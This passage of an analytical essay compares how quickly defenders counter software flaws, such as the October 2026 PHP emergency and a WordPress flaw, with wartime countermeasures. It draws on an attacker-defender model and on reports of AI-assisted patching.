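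The backlog matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find, the attacker can use this many:

*x*(*N* − *fx*) / *N*

If there were 100 flaws, both sides found them all, and defenders fixed 12 per cent, 88 would remain open to attack. As both sides found more flaws, the number open to attack would start to fall before they had found everything only if defenders fixed more than half of what they found. The share fixed will end up above 12 per cent, because many reports are recent, but until it passes half, better tools on both sides would keep helping attackers. Defenders would gain little if both sides found the same flaws, because attackers can use a known flaw until someone fixes it.

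Companies that control their own code seem to respond faster. After security firms and software makers began using Anthropic's models, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. The ledger omits such fixes. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Neither figure shows how many serious flaws remain, but both suggest that the shortage of people is worst among volunteers.

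### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, either flaw let a stranger without a password run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of them, in which a request that reached PHP's memory limit at exactly the wrong moment could cause the program to treat half-finished data as valid.

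A security audit first found the memory flaw in 2024. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to run code, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing programs or causing other trouble. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. A review by AI companies in August 2026 made the problem look urgent.

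PHP had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but word leaked two days before. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, says the team moved the release forward by a day because of the leaks. Amazon had already recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

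| Clock starts at | Until the fixes of 21 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security audit, 2024 | About two years |
| Review by AI companies, August 2026 | About two months |
| First recorded attempt, 17 October 2026 | 4 days |

As with the acoustic torpedo, the answer depends heavily on the starting date. AI helped the developers recognise the danger faster, but it did not settle their disagreement about compatibility before August.

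Installing the fixes took longer than releasing them. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the update. Versions 8.1 and older receive no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. The commentator Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old routers and storage devices, which owners seldom update. These devices are at less risk if strangers cannot reach them over the internet.

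The flaws did less damage than many people had feared. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts to exploit them became widespread soon after the release, but about a week later Sanabria had seen successful attacks only on decoy servers that researchers had set up. The defenders were partly lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit and the people with working attack code had not published it.

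PHP's first fix was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of them left over from the October repair. An update due that day was also meant to close a flaw that had been public since 23 October, so attackers had known of it for almost four weeks.

### How weapons differ from software

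Several of the delays in countering the PHP flaws also occurred with older weapons. PHP's developers did not act on a 2024 warning, much as the Pentagon was slow to buy mine-resistant vehicles it already knew about. Owners of old PHP versions are in a similar position to the merchant crews who never received noisemakers against acoustic torpedoes. In each case, faster design would have helped little, because the defenders still had to decide on a counter or get it to the people who needed it.

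But a software counter is much easier to distribute than a physical one, such as a gas mask or a Patriot interceptor. When WordPress developers fixed a critical flaw in the website-building program on 17 July 2026, they forced automatic updates on sites running the affected versions.

Even with software, how soon a defense reaches everyone depends on more than technology. The security company Wordfence gave its paying customers protection against the WordPress flaw on the day of the patch, but scheduled the same protection for its free users thirty days later, according to its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026).

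A patch can also help the attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Attackers were using the WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). In the wars described earlier, it was more often the defender who learned from the other side's equipment, by taking apart a captured mine or radar.

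Physical counters need tests and training as well as production. Programmers can run a patch through thousands of automatic tests in a day, whereas the gunners on the English coast took weeks to learn to use their new radars and fuzes against the V-1. AI could help by simulating trials or planning production, and the short drone cycles in Ukraine show that some equipment can change quickly when engineers work beside the troops. But a simulation's accuracy depends on what its designers know about the enemy's weapon, and soldiers still need time to practise skills such as putting on a gas mask in six seconds.

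Slow production also holds back attackers who use physical weapons. A hacker can copy an attack program thousands of times with almost no effort, so in the model *P* is close to zero and the lag depends almost entirely on how fast defenders install patches. But a country with a new missile design has to build the missiles before it can use them. Germany's slow production of magnetic mines gave Britain time to find a counter before the mines could do the most damage. If AI speeds up only design, new physical weapons will probably arrive more slowly than new software attacks, and a defender that watches the attacker's factories may still get months of warning.
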